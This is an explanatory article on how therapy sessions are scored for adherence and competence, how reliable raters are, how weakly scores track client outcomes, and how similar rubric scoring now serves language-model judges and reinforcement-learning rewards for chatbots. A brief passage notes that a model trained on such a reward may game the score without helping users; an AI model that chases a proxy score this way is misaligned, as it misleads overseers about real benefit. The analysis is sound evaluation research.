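# Therapist adherence and competence ratings as a precedent for grading conversations from transcripts

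## What are adherence and competence ratings?

Adherence and competence ratings are scores that trained raters give to recorded psychotherapy sessions. The rater listens to a session, watches it or reads a transcript, and uses a standard scale to score how closely the therapist followed the treatment (adherence) and how skillfully they delivered it (competence). Researchers, training courses and health services treat these scores as a measure of the therapy's quality. The scores are based only on the session, not on whether the client later recovered.

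Many of the scales are for cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment in which client and therapist work on the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going. Two that recur in the research are the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS), which has 11 items, each scored from 0 to 6, and the Cognitive Therapy Scale-Revised (CTS-R), a 12-item version common in Britain.

Rating adherence and competence well takes a lot of work. Power, Noble and colleagues (2022), in *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes*, call for a validated scale with a detailed scoring manual, more than one rater, and a random sample of sessions from the different phases of a therapy. In the trial protocol *Individual psychotherapy for cluster-C personality disorders*, the investigators planned to record every individual session of three different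 therapies and give a random 20% of the recordings to independent judges who did not know which treatment the client had been assigned. Each therapy needed its own adherence scale, and the team had to build one of the three.

### Adherence, competence and integrity

Adherence is the extent to which a therapist uses the techniques a treatment prescribes and avoids those it rules out. Competence is how skilfully the therapist uses those techniques and how well their use suits the client.

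Adherence and competence ratings can differ for the same session. Suppose a CBT manual for depression asks the therapist to agree on an agenda, review last week's homework, pick one gloomy thought, test it against the evidence and set new homework. The client arrives having just heard that her brother is seriously ill. One therapist goes through all five steps in order. He asks the client for evidence that "everything goes wrong" while she is in tears, and he doesn't notice that she has stopped answering. His adherence is high, but his competence is low. Another therapist drops the agenda, draws out what the client fears most, and spends the hour on how the family got through an earlier death. This therapist listens very well, but she tests no thought and sets no homework, so her adherence is low.

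Her competence is harder to score, because competence here means skill with the treatment's own techniques, and she used hardly any of them. For this reason, Power and colleagues treat some rating of adherence as a precondition for rating competence. She gets more credit for her listening if the scale has items for general skills such as collaboration and understanding, as the CTRS does. Adherence scales also differ in whether they list only the techniques a therapist should use or also the ones to avoid.

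Integrity combines adherence and competence with distinctness, which is whether a listener could tell the treatment from a rival one. *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research* reviews a trial of two therapies for borderline personality disorder in which a psychologist who did not know the allocation listened to one randomly chosen session from each patient and named the right treatment for 85 of 86 tapes. The treatments were clearly distinct, but raters also gave the therapists in one arm an average competence score of 73, against 60 in the other, and the arm with the higher score had the better results. The review considers the difference in competence a threat to the comparison, since better delivery might explain some of that treatment's apparent advantage.

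"Fidelity" is the looser term. Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar (2019), in *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis of the relationship between adherence, competence*, observe that its meaning varies from study to study and often includes things like the amount of treatment clients receive. "Fidelity rating" is a convenient general term for any score a rater gives a session for adherence, competence or integrity.

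### From trials to training and services

The ratings grew out of a problem with trials that compare talking treatments. A drug trial can specify what is in a pill, but therapists may do much the same thing under both treatments' names, or do one of them badly. If the trial then finds no difference, nobody can tell whether the treatments are equally good or whether the therapists failed to deliver one of them properly.

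Researchers responded by writing manuals. Garfield, in *The therapist as a neglected variable in psychotherapy research*, describes how investigators could train therapists to follow a manual and monitor them so that they did not "drift" from it. The US National Institute of Mental Health ran its large depression trial this way. Waltz, Addis and colleagues, in *Testing the integrity of a psychotherapy protocol*, call such monitoring a manipulation check, the experimenter's term for a test of whether what the experiment was meant to vary did vary. They wanted trials to check competence as well as adherence to the manual.

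Most trials did not do this well. In *Treatment Integrity in Psychotherapy Research*, Perepletchikova, Treat and Kazdin reviewed published studies and judged that investigators had adequately addressed integrity for only 3.50% of the treatments. Investigators addressed it better for skill-building treatments such as CBT than for psychodynamic therapy and nondirective counselling.

When a scale serves as a manipulation check, it only has to show that the therapists did roughly what the manual describes. A trial can pass that check even if small differences in score mean nothing for clients. Later uses require more of the scale. According to the encyclopedia entry *Therapist Adherence and Competence in Psychotherapy Research* (2015), developers made the measures to assess integrity, and researchers also use them to test whether higher scores go with better results. There was a practical reason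 to hope for such a link, because treatments that do well in trials sometimes do less well in ordinary clinics. Collyer and colleagues report that supporters of manual-based treatments argue the cause may be uneven delivery rather than the treatments themselves. If they are right, a service could improve its results by monitoring its therapists' scores.

Training courses adopted the scales as examinations. Health Education England's *National Curriculum for High Intensity Cognitive Behavioural Therapy Courses* (2022) specifies that courses assess trainee CBT therapists in the English health service on CTS-R ratings of recorded sessions, written assignments, and their clients' results. The stated aim is to bring trainees to a level of competence at which they could obtain the outcomes reported in national clinical guidelines. At the University of Sheffield, one of the CTS-R ratings that a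 supervisor gives a trainee must be above 36 out of 72.

Professional bodies use recordings similarly when they accredit qualified therapists. Applicants to the Academy of Cognitive and Behavioral Therapies submit session audio and a written account of a case, and raters score the audio on the CTRS (*Become a Certified CBT Therapist*). The Beck Institute's own certification requires at least 22 points on the CTRS-R, a newer revision of the scale (not the British CTS-R). AF-CBT, a CBT programme for families, counts only recordings that score above 80% for fidelity (*Clinician Certification*). In all three schemes the candidate submits the recordings, whereas a good trial samples sessions at random, so a pass is better evidence of what a therapist can do than of what he or she usually does.

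Services have been slower to adopt session ratings. Under NHS England's *NHS talking therapies manual* (2018), the national service for anxiety and depression relies on accredited training and weekly supervision to ensure the quality of its workforce. Some services do require therapists to demonstrate adherence and competence as part of their practice, according to Power and colleagues. But *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* reports that few researchers have looked at what ratings of CBT competence show in ordinary psychiatric clinics.

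All these later uses assume that clients do better when the scores are higher, which is contested. Power and colleagues say the field has split over the last decade on whether therapists need to carry out specific techniques. Those who think they don't put more weight on things that most therapies share, such as the alliance (the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on goals and tasks).

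### Outcomes and correlations

To test the assumption, researchers need to measure outcome outside the rated session. Outcome is the change in a client's symptoms, functioning or behaviour. Often the client fills in a questionnaire before treatment and again at the end. English CBT trainees work with a national system that collects symptom and disability measures at every session. A client's remark in the session, such as "that really helped", is not an outcome, even if the rater gives the therapist a higher fidelity rating because of it.

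Most studies then report a correlation, written r, between ratings and outcomes. To compute it, take each client's fidelity rating and outcome, express both as distances from their averages in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread), multiply the two numbers for each client, and average the products:

r = average of (z<sub>rating</sub> × z<sub>outcome</sub>)

The correlation, r, ranges from −1 to 1. It is 1 when outcomes rise with ratings exactly along a straight line, and 0 when the two have no linear relationship. If improvement is scored as positive and r = 0.2, a client whose session was rated one standard deviation above average is expected to improve 0.2 standard deviations more than the average client.

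The square of the correlation r gives the share of the variance in clients' outcomes that is associated with differences in the ratings. A correlation of 0.2 corresponds to 4%, and one of 0.1 to 1%. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* concludes from a correlation of less than 0.10 between adherence and outcome that adherence would account for less than 1% of the variance in outcome. Average correlations between competence and outcome range from close to zero to 0.38, depending on the review and the disorder.

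Squaring a correlation can make a weak link sound more negligible than it is. Suppose that half of all clients recover and that half of all clients have highly rated therapists. A correlation of 0.1 then means that 55% of clients with highly rated therapists recover, compared with 45% of the others. A health service would care about that difference if it could produce it by raising therapists' ratings, but the correlation alone does not show that it could.

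### Language-model judges and reward

Developers now rate chatbot conversations in a similar way. A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that continues or replies to the text it receives. A language-model judge is a language model prompted to score a conversation against written criteria. Developers use judges mainly because human raters are slow and expensive. *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) gives its judge a whole conversation between a therapy chatbot and a simulated patient, together with the CTRS scoring rubric and examples of each skill. The judge returns 11 scores from 0 to 6, plus a yes or no for each of four kinds of unsafe behaviour, such as failing to respond to a crisis. *CCD-CBT* (2026) compares counselling chatbots on a shortened CTRS with six skills.

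A developer can also use the score to train the chatbot by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model produces responses, each receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make responses with higher rewards more likely. Huang and colleagues base the reward on the judge's scores. The chatbot holds several conversations with the same simulated patient, the judge scores each one, and the algorithm shifts the chatbot towards the behaviour in the conversations that scored better than the others. This repeats with other patients. Since the simulated patient is also a language model, no step measures whether a person got better.

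A developer can use the same method without therapy scales, by having one model score any chat for how much it benefited the user and training another to raise that score. As in psychotherapy, someone or something outside the conversation scores it from the record against written criteria, and the therapist or model then learns to score higher. In both cases, the benefit people care about, such as relief from depression over the following months, mostly comes after the recording ends.

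### Three separate questions

Scores should be consistent. Two raters who hear the same session should give it about the same score, and so should a language-model judge that grades the same chat twice. An inconsistent score is mostly noise, so there is little point in asking what it predicts. But consistency is easy to achieve when the criteria are superficial. Raters could agree perfectly on whether a therapist announced an agenda, even if the agenda made no difference to anyone.

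The correlation r measures how closely the score tracks benefit, and calculating it requires outcome data from outside the session. Agreement between a language-model judge and human experts does not show whether the score tracks benefit, because the experts read the same transcript and both sets of ratings may reflect the same mistaken idea of what helps.

A positive correlation between therapists' scores and client outcomes doesn't show that raising the scores would help clients. Some clients arrive motivated, do their homework and talk freely. They make their therapists look skilled, and they would probably have recovered sooner with anyone. If such clients explain the correlation, a course that raised therapists' scores would not help clients. Trying to raise the score can also change what it measures. For example, a therapist who knows that asking for feedback earns points can ask for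 it by rote. A model in reinforcement learning is under much more pressure of this kind, because the reward is the only thing its training optimizes.

An experiment would answer this last question most clearly. Researchers could randomly assign therapists to training that raises their ratings or to no such training, then compare how their clients fare. They could also randomly assign people to a chatbot from before or after its training and follow them up. Correlations can't replace the experiment, even when they are near zero. If every therapist in a study already uses an essential technique, the ratings for it barely vary and can predict little about outcomes, even though clients would suffer if the therapists stopped using it.

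## How is a session scored, and do raters agree?

A rater using the CTRS listens to one session and scores the therapist on 11 items. Six cover general therapeutic skills: agenda, feedback, understanding, interpersonal effectiveness, collaboration and pacing. The other five cover skills more specific to cognitive therapy: guided discovery (helping clients reach their own conclusions through questions), focusing on key thoughts or behaviours, strategy for change, application of CBT techniques, and homework.

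### The CTRS and the CTS-R

The Beck Institute's *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS)* (2021) uses short descriptions, called anchors, to define scores of 0, 2, 4 and 6 on every item. On homework, a therapist gets 0 for not attempting to include any and 2 for having real trouble with it, for example by not reviewing last week's. Reviewing the old homework and setting a standard task that fits the session earns a 4, and a task that seems tailored to the client earns a 6. A rater who thinks the therapist falls between two anchors gives the odd number between them. The lowest anchor is about adherence and the higher ones are mostly about competence, so a single score reflects both.

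The total score is the sum of the item ratings, from 0 to 66, and by convention 40 counts as competent. That is an average of about 3.6 per item, between "satisfactory" and "good". Items are weighted equally, so a therapist who set no homework could still reach 40 with a 4 on each of the other ten items.

Two instructions to raters matter a lot if the score is meant to track benefit. The first is to allow for how difficult the patient seems, so raters score the therapist against a guess about how hard the job was. The second, which applies to strategy for change and application of techniques, is to ignore whether any change occurred. For strategy, raters judge how promising the plan seemed. This is reasonable in a measure of skill, since a good plan can fail, but it makes the score depend on the rater's own theory of what works.

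The British version, described in *Manual of the Revised Cognitive Therapy Scale (CTS-R)* (James, Blackburn and Reichelt, 2001), adds items for drawing out the client's emotions and behaviour. It bases the points from 0 to 6 on a model of how people acquire skill, in which novices follow taught rules rigidly and experts no longer use them. Raters keep the top marks for highly effective therapists, particularly those who stay effective with patients who are, for example, aggressive or avoidant.

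Blackburn, James and colleagues (2001), in *Cognitive Therapy Scale*, explain that a score of 0 means the therapist did not adhere to that part of the therapy, and 6 means the therapist adhered to it with very high skill. In the manual's version of the scale, highly inappropriate performance also gets a 0, so a therapist who leaves out a technique can get the same score as one who uses it very badly.

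The Newcastle centre where James and colleagues worked set its minimum standard at 36 out of 72, an average of 3 across the 12 items. Coughtrey, Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *Mental healthcare in paediatric epilepsy clinics*, also required at least 2 on every item and describe the combined rule as the national standard.

The extra condition can change whether a session passes. *A quantitative process evaluation of a feasibility randomised controlled trial* (Harrison, Zaremba and colleagues, 2025) lists the item scores for 15 sessions of a CBT programme for people with type 1 diabetes and disordered eating. One session totalled 45, above the required 36, but scored only 1 for applying change methods, the techniques meant to help the client improve, so it passes on the total but fails the stricter rule. Two other sessions both totalled 50, although one scored 5 for change methods and the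 other scored 2.

Scale developers can leave raters less room for judgment by breaking items into smaller questions. Miller (2022) did this in the Beck Institute's CTRS-R, where the rater's answers to a series of yes-or-no questions determine the score. To get a 3 for pacing, the therapist must move smoothly between the parts of the session, limit any unproductive discussion, and finish within 45 to 55 minutes. Raters will agree on how long the session lasted, but they still have to judge which discussion was unproductive.

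### Counting what the therapist says

Motivational interviewing is a counselling style in which the clinician draws out the client's own reasons for changing a habit such as heavy drinking. Researchers commonly score it with the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI), which, unlike the CBT scales, includes a count of particular things the clinician says.

The procedure comes from Moyers, Manuel and Ernst (2015), in *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1*. The coder needs to know the change goal in advance, for example drinking less, and then listens to a random 20-minute segment. Longer segments gave the developers trouble, partly because coders' attention flagged. The coder gives four overall ratings from 1 to 5, starting from 3 and moving up or down:

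- Cultivating change talk: how actively the clinician encourages the client's own arguments for change.
- Softening sustain talk: how well the clinician avoids dwelling on the client's arguments for staying the same.
- Partnership: how far the clinician shares power with the client.
- Empathy: how well the clinician grasps the client's point of view.

To produce the counts, the coder divides the clinician's speech into complete thoughts and labels most of them. A statement that gives back to clients some of what they have just said is labelled a reflection, which is simple if it adds little and complex if it adds substantial meaning. When a client complains about his wife's third speeding ticket in three months, Moyers and colleagues count "You're furious about this" as simple and "This is the last straw for you" as complex. Other labels cover asking questions, giving information, affirming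 a strength, seeking collaboration, emphasising the client's autonomy, persuading and confronting.

The coder then turns the ratings and counts into summary scores.

| Summary score | Calculation | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | (Cultivating change talk + Softening sustain talk) ÷ 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Relational | (Partnership + Empathy) ÷ 2 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Complex reflections | Complex reflections ÷ all reflections | 40% | 50% |
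| Reflections to questions | All reflections ÷ all questions | 1:1 | 2:1 |

Moyers and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds rest on expert opinion. No validity data supported them when the manual appeared.

Many of the counting rules settle doubtful cases, usually by giving less credit. A coder who can't tell whether a reflection is simple or complex records it as simple. Affirmations typically stop counting after the first two or three, because a clinician can overuse them. But the coder records at most one question for each uninterrupted stretch of clinician speech, so a clinician who asks four questions in a row has the same ratio as one who asks a single question and waits. The overall ratings are meant to account for this, since a string of fact-finding questions may lower the partnership score.

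The MITI also records almost nothing about how the client responds. Its most recent version, 4.2, is too brief to measure the client's change talk, according to *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code 4.2*, a page from CASAA, the addiction research centre at the University of New Mexico. Moyers and colleagues warn coders not to penalise clinicians whose clients offer no change talk.

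### One exchange, scored twice

Suppose a client who wants to cut down his drinking is telling his therapist about last week. "I was fine until Thursday," he says. "Then my boss tore into me and I had six pints. I always wreck it." The therapist replies, "One bad evening, and it feels as though the whole week is gone. What happened on the other days?" The client says he drank nothing from Monday to Wednesday, which he hasn't managed since the spring. "Three dry days in a row, for the first time in months," says the therapist. "How does that fit with always wrecking it?" The client says, "It doesn't, I suppose. But Thursday's the one my wife remembers." The therapist replies, "You wanted her to notice the other three. You'd do better to stay out of the pub on Thursdays."

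Real CTRS ratings cover a whole session, but two sensible raters could disagree even about this excerpt. On guided discovery, the anchor for a 4 describes a therapist who mostly helps the patient see things differently by examining evidence and weighing alternatives rather than through debate. Ann gives a 4 because the therapist asked for the missing evidence and let the client compare it with his belief. Ben gives a 3 because he thinks the question about "always wrecking it" contained its own answer and the last remark simply told the client what to do.

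On understanding, a therapist earns a 4 by picking up what clients convey indirectly as well as what they say outright. Ann gives a 5 because the therapist catches the client's discouragement and then his unspoken wish about his wife. Ben gives another 3 because the therapist, having found what was hurting the client, went straight on to advice. If Ben scored just one point lower than Ann on all 11 items, their totals would differ by 11, enough to separate a clear pass from a clear fail.

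The MITI counts leave less room for this but don't eliminate it. Ann records a complex reflection and a question in the therapist's first reply, a simple reflection and a question in the second, and a complex reflection and an instance of persuasion in the third. That makes three reflections and two questions, a ratio of 1.5 to 1, and 67% of the reflections are complex.

Ben thinks the first reflection added little to what the client had said, so he records it as simple. He treats the remark about three dry days as a lead-in to the question that followed, and under the manual's rules a lead-in doesn't count as a reflection. His ratio of reflections to questions is 1 to 1, and 50% of the reflections he counts are complex. A third coder might hear the remark about the dry days as an affirmation. Over 20 minutes many of these differences would cancel out, unless one coder consistently hears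 reflections as simple.

Hearing the tone would settle some of the doubts. "How does that fit with always wrecking it?" could sound curious or like cross-examination, and the client's laugh could be relief or resignation. The Beck Institute's form has a box for sessions rated from a transcript, yet its description of the top score for understanding includes the therapist's tone and non-verbal responses. Moyers and colleagues tell coders to rely on voice tone and context when deciding whether a remark is a confrontation or a reflection. In another coding manual, CASAA warns that transcripts are often inaccurate and leave out vocal cues, and that coders should rely on the recording as much as the text. Anyone who grades from the transcript alone lacks information that the scales' developers expected raters to have.

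### How closely raters agree

Researchers usually report inter-rater reliability as an intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between sessions and not from disagreement between raters:

ICC = V<sub>sessions</sub> ÷ (V<sub>sessions</sub> + V<sub>disagreement</sub>)

An ICC of 1 means the raters agree perfectly. At 0, their scores reveal nothing about which session was better.

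The first tests of the CTRS were only moderately encouraging. Dobson, Shaw and Vallis (1985), in *Reliability of a measure of the quality of cognitive therapy*, had four experienced raters score 21 videotaped sessions and found a significant positive correlation, which is a low standard for a measuring instrument. Researchers still cite Vallis and colleagues' *The Cognitive Therapy Scale* (1986). Huang and colleagues quote its reliability coefficient as 0.59 and call it moderate. If that figure is an ICC, about two fifths of the variance in scores came from disagreement between raters.

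Later reliability figures are higher on average. Kühne, Meister and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable Are Therapeutic Competence Ratings?*, combined 20 coefficients from 20 studies and got a pooled ICC of 0.82. Most of the studies dealt with CBT and depression, used the Cognitive Therapy Scale, worked from video and trained their raters. Reliability varies a great deal between studies, probably with the raters' expertise and training, so 0.82 is a reasonable figure to expect from a well-run research team, but less so from a busy clinic.

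Part of the gap between 0.59 and 0.82 could also come from averaging. If several raters score each session and the researchers use the mean, their individual errors partly cancel. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings when a single rating has reliability r:

R<sub>k</sub> = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If one rater's reliability is 0.59, the average of two raters' scores has a reliability of 0.74, and the average of three has 0.81. A trial that averages three ordinary raters can therefore report about the same reliability as a trial with one excellent rater, so readers comparing them need to know how many raters each trial averaged.

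Even when the ICC is high, any one score can be off by several points. Harrison and colleagues report an ICC of 0.81, although only four of their recordings had a second rater, so the figure is uncertain. If it is right, the typical error is about 4 points on the CTS-R total. (The totals in their table have a standard deviation of 8.9, and 8.9 × √(1 − 0.81) is 3.9.) Their 15 sessions include totals of 35, 36 and 37, which an error of 4 points makes indistinguishable, even though the first fails and the other two pass.

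Reliability also depends on how much the therapists in the sample differ in skill. If they are all about equally good, their scores vary less, and the same amount of disagreement between raters makes up a larger share of the variance. Coughtrey and colleagues rated 251 sessions delivered by health professionals they had newly trained in CBT, and the total scores had a standard deviation of about 4.9 points, roughly half of Harrison and colleagues' figure. If their raters' errors were as large as those of Harrison and colleagues' raters, the ICC would have been only about 0.37. Reliability that low also pulls any correlation between scores and outcome towards zero.

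Coughtrey and colleagues reported 100% agreement on whether the 30 sessions rated by a second expert passed or failed. Both raters passed all 30, so they would have agreed just as well if they had passed every session regardless of quality. The result is some reassurance that no session was awful, but it isn't evidence that the raters could tell a good session from a mediocre one.

Trained raters who hear the same recording may disagree about a therapist's competence partly because they judge specific things the therapist did differently. *Revisiting How We Assess Therapist Competence in Cognitive Therapy* (Schmidt, Strunk and colleagues, 2018) examined experts' judgments of such behaviours in one session from each of six therapists. Experts who departed from the consensus about those behaviours also gave more discrepant competence scores. Ann and Ben similarly heard the same question, but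 only one of them thought it was good.

Even experienced raters may disagree. *Judging clinical competence using structured observation tools: A cautionary tale* tested the CTS-R and a newer scale with six experienced raters who worked independently.

Raters find it harder to agree on some items than on others. The *Cognitive Therapy Scale Rating Manual* (Young and Beck, 1980), the original guide to the CTRS, singles out understanding and interpersonal effectiveness as hard to agree on. More than 40 years later, Huang and colleagues had two licensed CBT practitioners score short simulated therapy dialogues on the same items. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

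| CTRS item | Alpha, two practitioners |
|---|---|
| Pacing | 0.72 |
| Homework | 0.70 |
| Feedback | 0.66 |
| Collaboration | 0.57 |
| Strategy for change | 0.55 |
| Agenda | 0.46 |
| Understanding | 0.44 |
| Focusing on key thoughts or behaviours | 0.41 |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | 0.37 |
| Application of techniques | 0.35 |
| Guided discovery | 0.23 |

These dialogues were only ten turns long and the therapist was a language model, so the exact values may not carry over to hour-long sessions with people. The order is still plausible. Raters agree most on items with something definite to identify, such as a homework task or a request for feedback, and least on guided discovery and technique, which are central to CBT. Agenda is an exception, since it should be easy to rate.

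Some of the disagreement is about how strictly the two practitioners score. For guided discovery, the correlation between their rankings of the dialogues was 0.54, well above the alpha of 0.23. For collaboration, the correlation was 0.79 and alpha was 0.57. Rank correlation ignores a constant difference between a strict rater and a lenient one, whereas alpha counts it as disagreement. Such a difference matters little if one rater scores every therapist and the scores are used only to rank them, but it matters a lot if therapists have different raters and must all reach the same pass mark.

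### Halo effects

Young and Beck thought the halo effect was the most serious problem with raters. A rater who likes a therapist tends to give high marks on everything, and one who thinks the session is bad tends to give low marks. Young and Beck's remedy was to have raters write down good and bad points as they listened, because few therapists are uniformly good or bad.

James and colleagues dealt with the related problem of the same good behaviour earning marks under several headings. For example, collaboration while setting the agenda counts only under the agenda item, and questions meant to help clients discover things for themselves count under guided discovery.

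Halo effects, in which a rater's general impression influences every item score, can raise a scale's internal consistency. This measures how closely the items rise and fall together, and researchers often treat it as a sign of quality. Coughtrey and colleagues describe the CTS-R as having high internal consistency and variable inter-rater reliability. Halo effects would produce this combination, because each rater's item scores would be consistent with each other while general impressions differed from rater to rater.

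The same problem affects the division into general skills and skills specific to CBT. If raters could separate the two, some sessions should score high on one group and low on the other. In Harrison and colleagues' table, the sum of the first five items (agenda, feedback, collaboration, pacing and interpersonal effectiveness) correlates with the sum of the remaining seven at about 0.63, though with 15 sessions the true value could be much lower or higher. Therapists who are good at one group of skills may well be good at the other, and scores from a single rater can't distinguish that from a halo effect. Having one rater score only the general items and another only the CBT items would help, because one person's overall impression could then no longer affect both scores.

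Knowing the therapist is another source of halo. In Coughtrey and colleagues' study, one of the two clinicians who rated the 251 sessions had also supervised therapists in the trial. The second expert, who rated 30 of the sessions, came from outside the team. Supervisors and independent judges who rate the same therapist tend not to agree very well, which is one reason researchers treat outside raters as the standard.

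### Observers, therapists and clients

Patients and therapists can also fill in rating forms, at far lower cost. For *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, a study at two clinics in Stockholm, researchers wrote a 26-item adherence scale in plain language, with versions for patients, therapists and observers. Patients rated their therapists' adherence as high, therapists rated their own as moderate to high, and observers rated it as moderate.

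The three groups were rating different things, so their scores don't establish that patients are generous or that observers are more accurate. Patients and therapists looked back on the whole treatment, while observers heard only the fifth session. No therapist uses every technique in one hour, so the researchers dropped four items from the observer version and counted only the two highest-rated items for each group of techniques. That helps, but the observers' ratings still cover only one session.

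The observers were psychologists who taught advanced CBT courses. They practised for eight hours on three sessions, none of which involved a depressed patient. They were later found to have been inconsistent in coding behavioural activation, a treatment for depression that gets people doing things again, and the researchers had the item recoded for all 12 patients whose main diagnosis was depression.

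Therapists' reports seem more trustworthy on what they did than on how well they did it. A therapist can remember whether they set homework, but may be tempted to overrate how skilfully they set it. When Coughtrey and colleagues checked therapists' records of session content against 251 recordings, the two agreed in 92% of cases, and most of the discrepancies were clerical. Harrison and colleagues found that every tool therapists had reported using was in the recording.

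Observers can hear only the sessions that clients allow them to hear. In Stockholm, 38 of the 130 patients approached declined to take part, 18 of them because they were uncomfortable about being recorded. Five of the 20 people in Harrison and colleagues' treatment group did not consent to recording or to the use of their data. If the unrecorded sessions are the awkward or painful ones, ratings will make a service look smoother than it is.

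### How many sessions does a therapist's score need?

Inter-rater reliability measures how closely two people would agree when scoring the same session. But trainers and employers want to know how good a therapist usually is. For that purpose, differences between clients and between sessions are noise, just as differences between raters are.

The variance in a large set of session scores can be split into parts:

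V<sub>total</sub> = V<sub>therapist</sub> + V<sub>client</sub> + V<sub>session</sub> + V<sub>rater</sub>

The therapist part is the lasting difference between therapists. The client part arises because the same therapist does better with some clients than with others. The session part arises because the same therapist and client have good and bad days, or work on something that gives more or less room for technique. The rater part is disagreement about the same recording, plus any leftover error.

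Suppose the shares are 30%, 20%, 30% and 20% (invented figures). Two raters of the same session differ only in the last part, so the inter-rater reliability is 0.80, which most journals would accept. But only 30% of the variance reflects lasting differences between therapists, so a single session has a reliability of 0.30 as a measure of the therapist.

The Spearman-Brown formula works for sessions just as it does for raters. Rearranged, it gives the number of sessions n needed to lift a single-session reliability r to a target R:

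n = R × (1 − r) ÷ (r × (1 − R))

For r = 0.30 and a target of 0.80, n is 0.80 × 0.70 ÷ (0.30 × 0.20), or 9.3, so the therapist needs ten sessions.

| Reliability of one session | Sessions to reach 0.70 | Sessions to reach 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 10 | 16 |
| 0.30 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 4 |

These numbers assume that each session is an independent draw, with a different client and rater. Ten sessions with one client raise reliability much less, because that client's effect on the therapist is present in every session. With the invented shares above, the reliability would be 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.20 + 0.50 ÷ 10), or about 0.55, and more sessions with the same client could not raise it above 0.60. If therapists choose which recordings to submit, the formula does not apply.

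Few services could have experts listen to ten full sessions from every therapist. The Stockholm researchers instead tested competence in role-plays, with a trained person playing a standardised patient. Giving every therapist the same client removes most of the variance due to clients, so a single hour is more informative. On the CTS-R, their 29 therapists averaged 40.5 with a standard deviation of 6.5, and 76% scored at least 36. However, the score describes only how a therapist treats one cooperative, fictional client on a day when the therapist expects a test. Only recordings of ordinary sessions can show how the same therapist handles a frightened or silent client in everyday practice.

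## Do clients of higher-rated therapists improve more?

Clients of higher-rated therapists seem to improve slightly more on average, and the evidence is better for competence than for adherence. Since 2010, four meta-analyses, which average the results of separate studies and give larger studies more weight, have covered studies that compare these ratings with outcomes. Most of the average correlations lie between zero and 0.25. The largest review found a small link for competence, but no clear link in the few studies that took account of which therapist treated which client.

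### The first three reviews

*Therapist Adherence/Competence and Treatment Outcome* (Webb, DeRubeis and Barber, 2010) drew on 36 studies and found average correlations with outcome of 0.02 for adherence and 0.07 for competence. Neither was statistically significant, so averages of that size could easily arise by chance if there were no link.

Studies of depression were an exception. In these, competence correlated with outcome at 0.28, according to *Teacher Competence in Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Therapy for Depression* (Huijbers, Crane and colleagues, 2017). But there were only five studies, three of CBT and one each of interpersonal and psychodynamic therapy. One possible reason for the exception is that the Cognitive Therapy Scale was written for the treatment of depression and nobody has established that it measures the right skills for other problems, as *Investigating the relationship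 between competence and patient outcome with CBT* (Branson, Shafran and Myles, 2015) reports.

Zarafonitis-Müller, Kuhr and Bechdolf (2014) looked only at CBT and found higher figures. Power and colleagues report that, across the seven studies, competence correlated with outcome at 0.24 overall and 0.38 for depression. Adherence was again not significantly related to outcome.

The pattern was reversed in young people. Collyer and colleagues reviewed 35 studies of clients aged up to 21 and found a significant average correlation of 0.096 between adherence and outcome, based on 29 results. The average correlations for competence (0.026, from nine results) and for combined scores (0.06, from five) were not significant.

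Of the 29 studies of adherence, 24 reported a significant link with at least one outcome, but the average link was very small. Counting the studies that found a link would have made adherence seem much more closely tied to outcomes, because a study that measures several outcomes has several chances to find a link and needs only one to count as a success.

Even 0.096 may be too high, because Collyer and colleagues included only published papers, and journals may be less likely to publish studies that find no relationship. A test for this bias showed no sign of it, but the test is weak with so few studies. The average fell to 0.07 when they adjusted for moderate publication bias and became negative when they adjusted for severe bias. Webb and colleagues included unpublished dissertations, which may partly explain why their average for adherence was lower.

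Outside observers rated adherence in only 13 of the 29 studies. In the others, the ratings came from therapists, supervisors, clients, or clients and therapists together. The source of the ratings made no significant difference, though the average was lowest, at 0.04, when clients alone rated adherence.

### The largest review

Power and colleagues collected 62 studies of adults. They included only scores that trained raters gave to recordings or transcripts of real sessions, which excluded role-plays and therapists' self-ratings. On average, the raters scored about a third of each client's sessions. Power and colleagues defined outcome as the client's state at the end of treatment, so the results provide little evidence about whether any benefit lasted.

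The reviewers distinguished studies that treated every client as a separate case from those that used hierarchical, or multilevel, analysis to account for which clients shared a therapist.

| Rating | Analysis | Samples | Clients | Average r | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence | Ordinary | 37 | 2,015 | 0.06 | −0.03 to 0.16 |
| Adherence | Grouped | 8 | 653 | 0.04 | −0.18 to 0.25 |
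| Competence | Ordinary | 32 | 4,082 | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.26 |
| Competence | Grouped | 7 | 517 | 0.03 | −0.15 to 0.21 |
| Integrity | Ordinary | 4 | 538 | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.23 |
| Integrity | Grouped | 3 | 405 | 0.23 | 0.01 to 0.43 |

The 95% interval is the range of true averages that fit the data reasonably well. Both intervals for adherence include zero. The ordinary analyses show a small link for competence that is unlikely to be due to chance, but the grouped analyses show almost none.

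### Why it matters who treated whom

Clients of the same therapist tend to have somewhat similar outcomes, so each one adds less information than a client of a new therapist would. If m clients see each therapist, and therapists account for a share s of the variance in outcomes, then n clients are worth only

n<sub>effective</sub> = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × s)

independent ones when researchers compare therapists' scores. Suppose that ten therapists see ten clients each and that s is 5%. The 100 clients are then worth about 69. An ordinary analysis counts all 100, so it makes the result look more certain than it is.

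Grouping can also separate two comparisons that an ordinary analysis mixes together. The first is whether therapists with high average scores get better average results. The second is whether clients whose sessions scored well do better than the same therapist's other clients. A service that hires or trains therapists cares mainly about the first. A difference within a caseload could reflect only how motivated each client was.

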